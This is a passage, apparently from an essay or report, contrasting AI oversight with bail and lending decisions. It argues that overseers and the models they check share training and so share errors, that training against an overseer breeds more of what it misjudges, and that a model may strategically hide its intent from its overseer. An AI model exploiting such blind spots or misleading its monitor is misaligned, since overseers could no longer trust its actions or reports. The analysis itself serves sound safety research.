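AI oversight differs in two ways from the decisions in the bail and lending studies. An AI overseer and the model it checks have often learned from much of the same text, and may be copies of one model, so they tend to get the same cases wrong. Defendants and borrowers have no such connection to the judge or model assessing them. Training a model against an overseer also produces more of the work that the overseer misjudges, whereas a bail score that misjudges a certain kind of defendant does not bring more such defendants to court.

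A model may also try to mislead its overseer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn readers not to rely on their system for protection against a model that strategically hides its intent.

An AI overseer's blind spot can also affect more decisions than a bail judge's. The judge hears cases in one courtroom, while one company's overseer may approve actions for all its customers at once.
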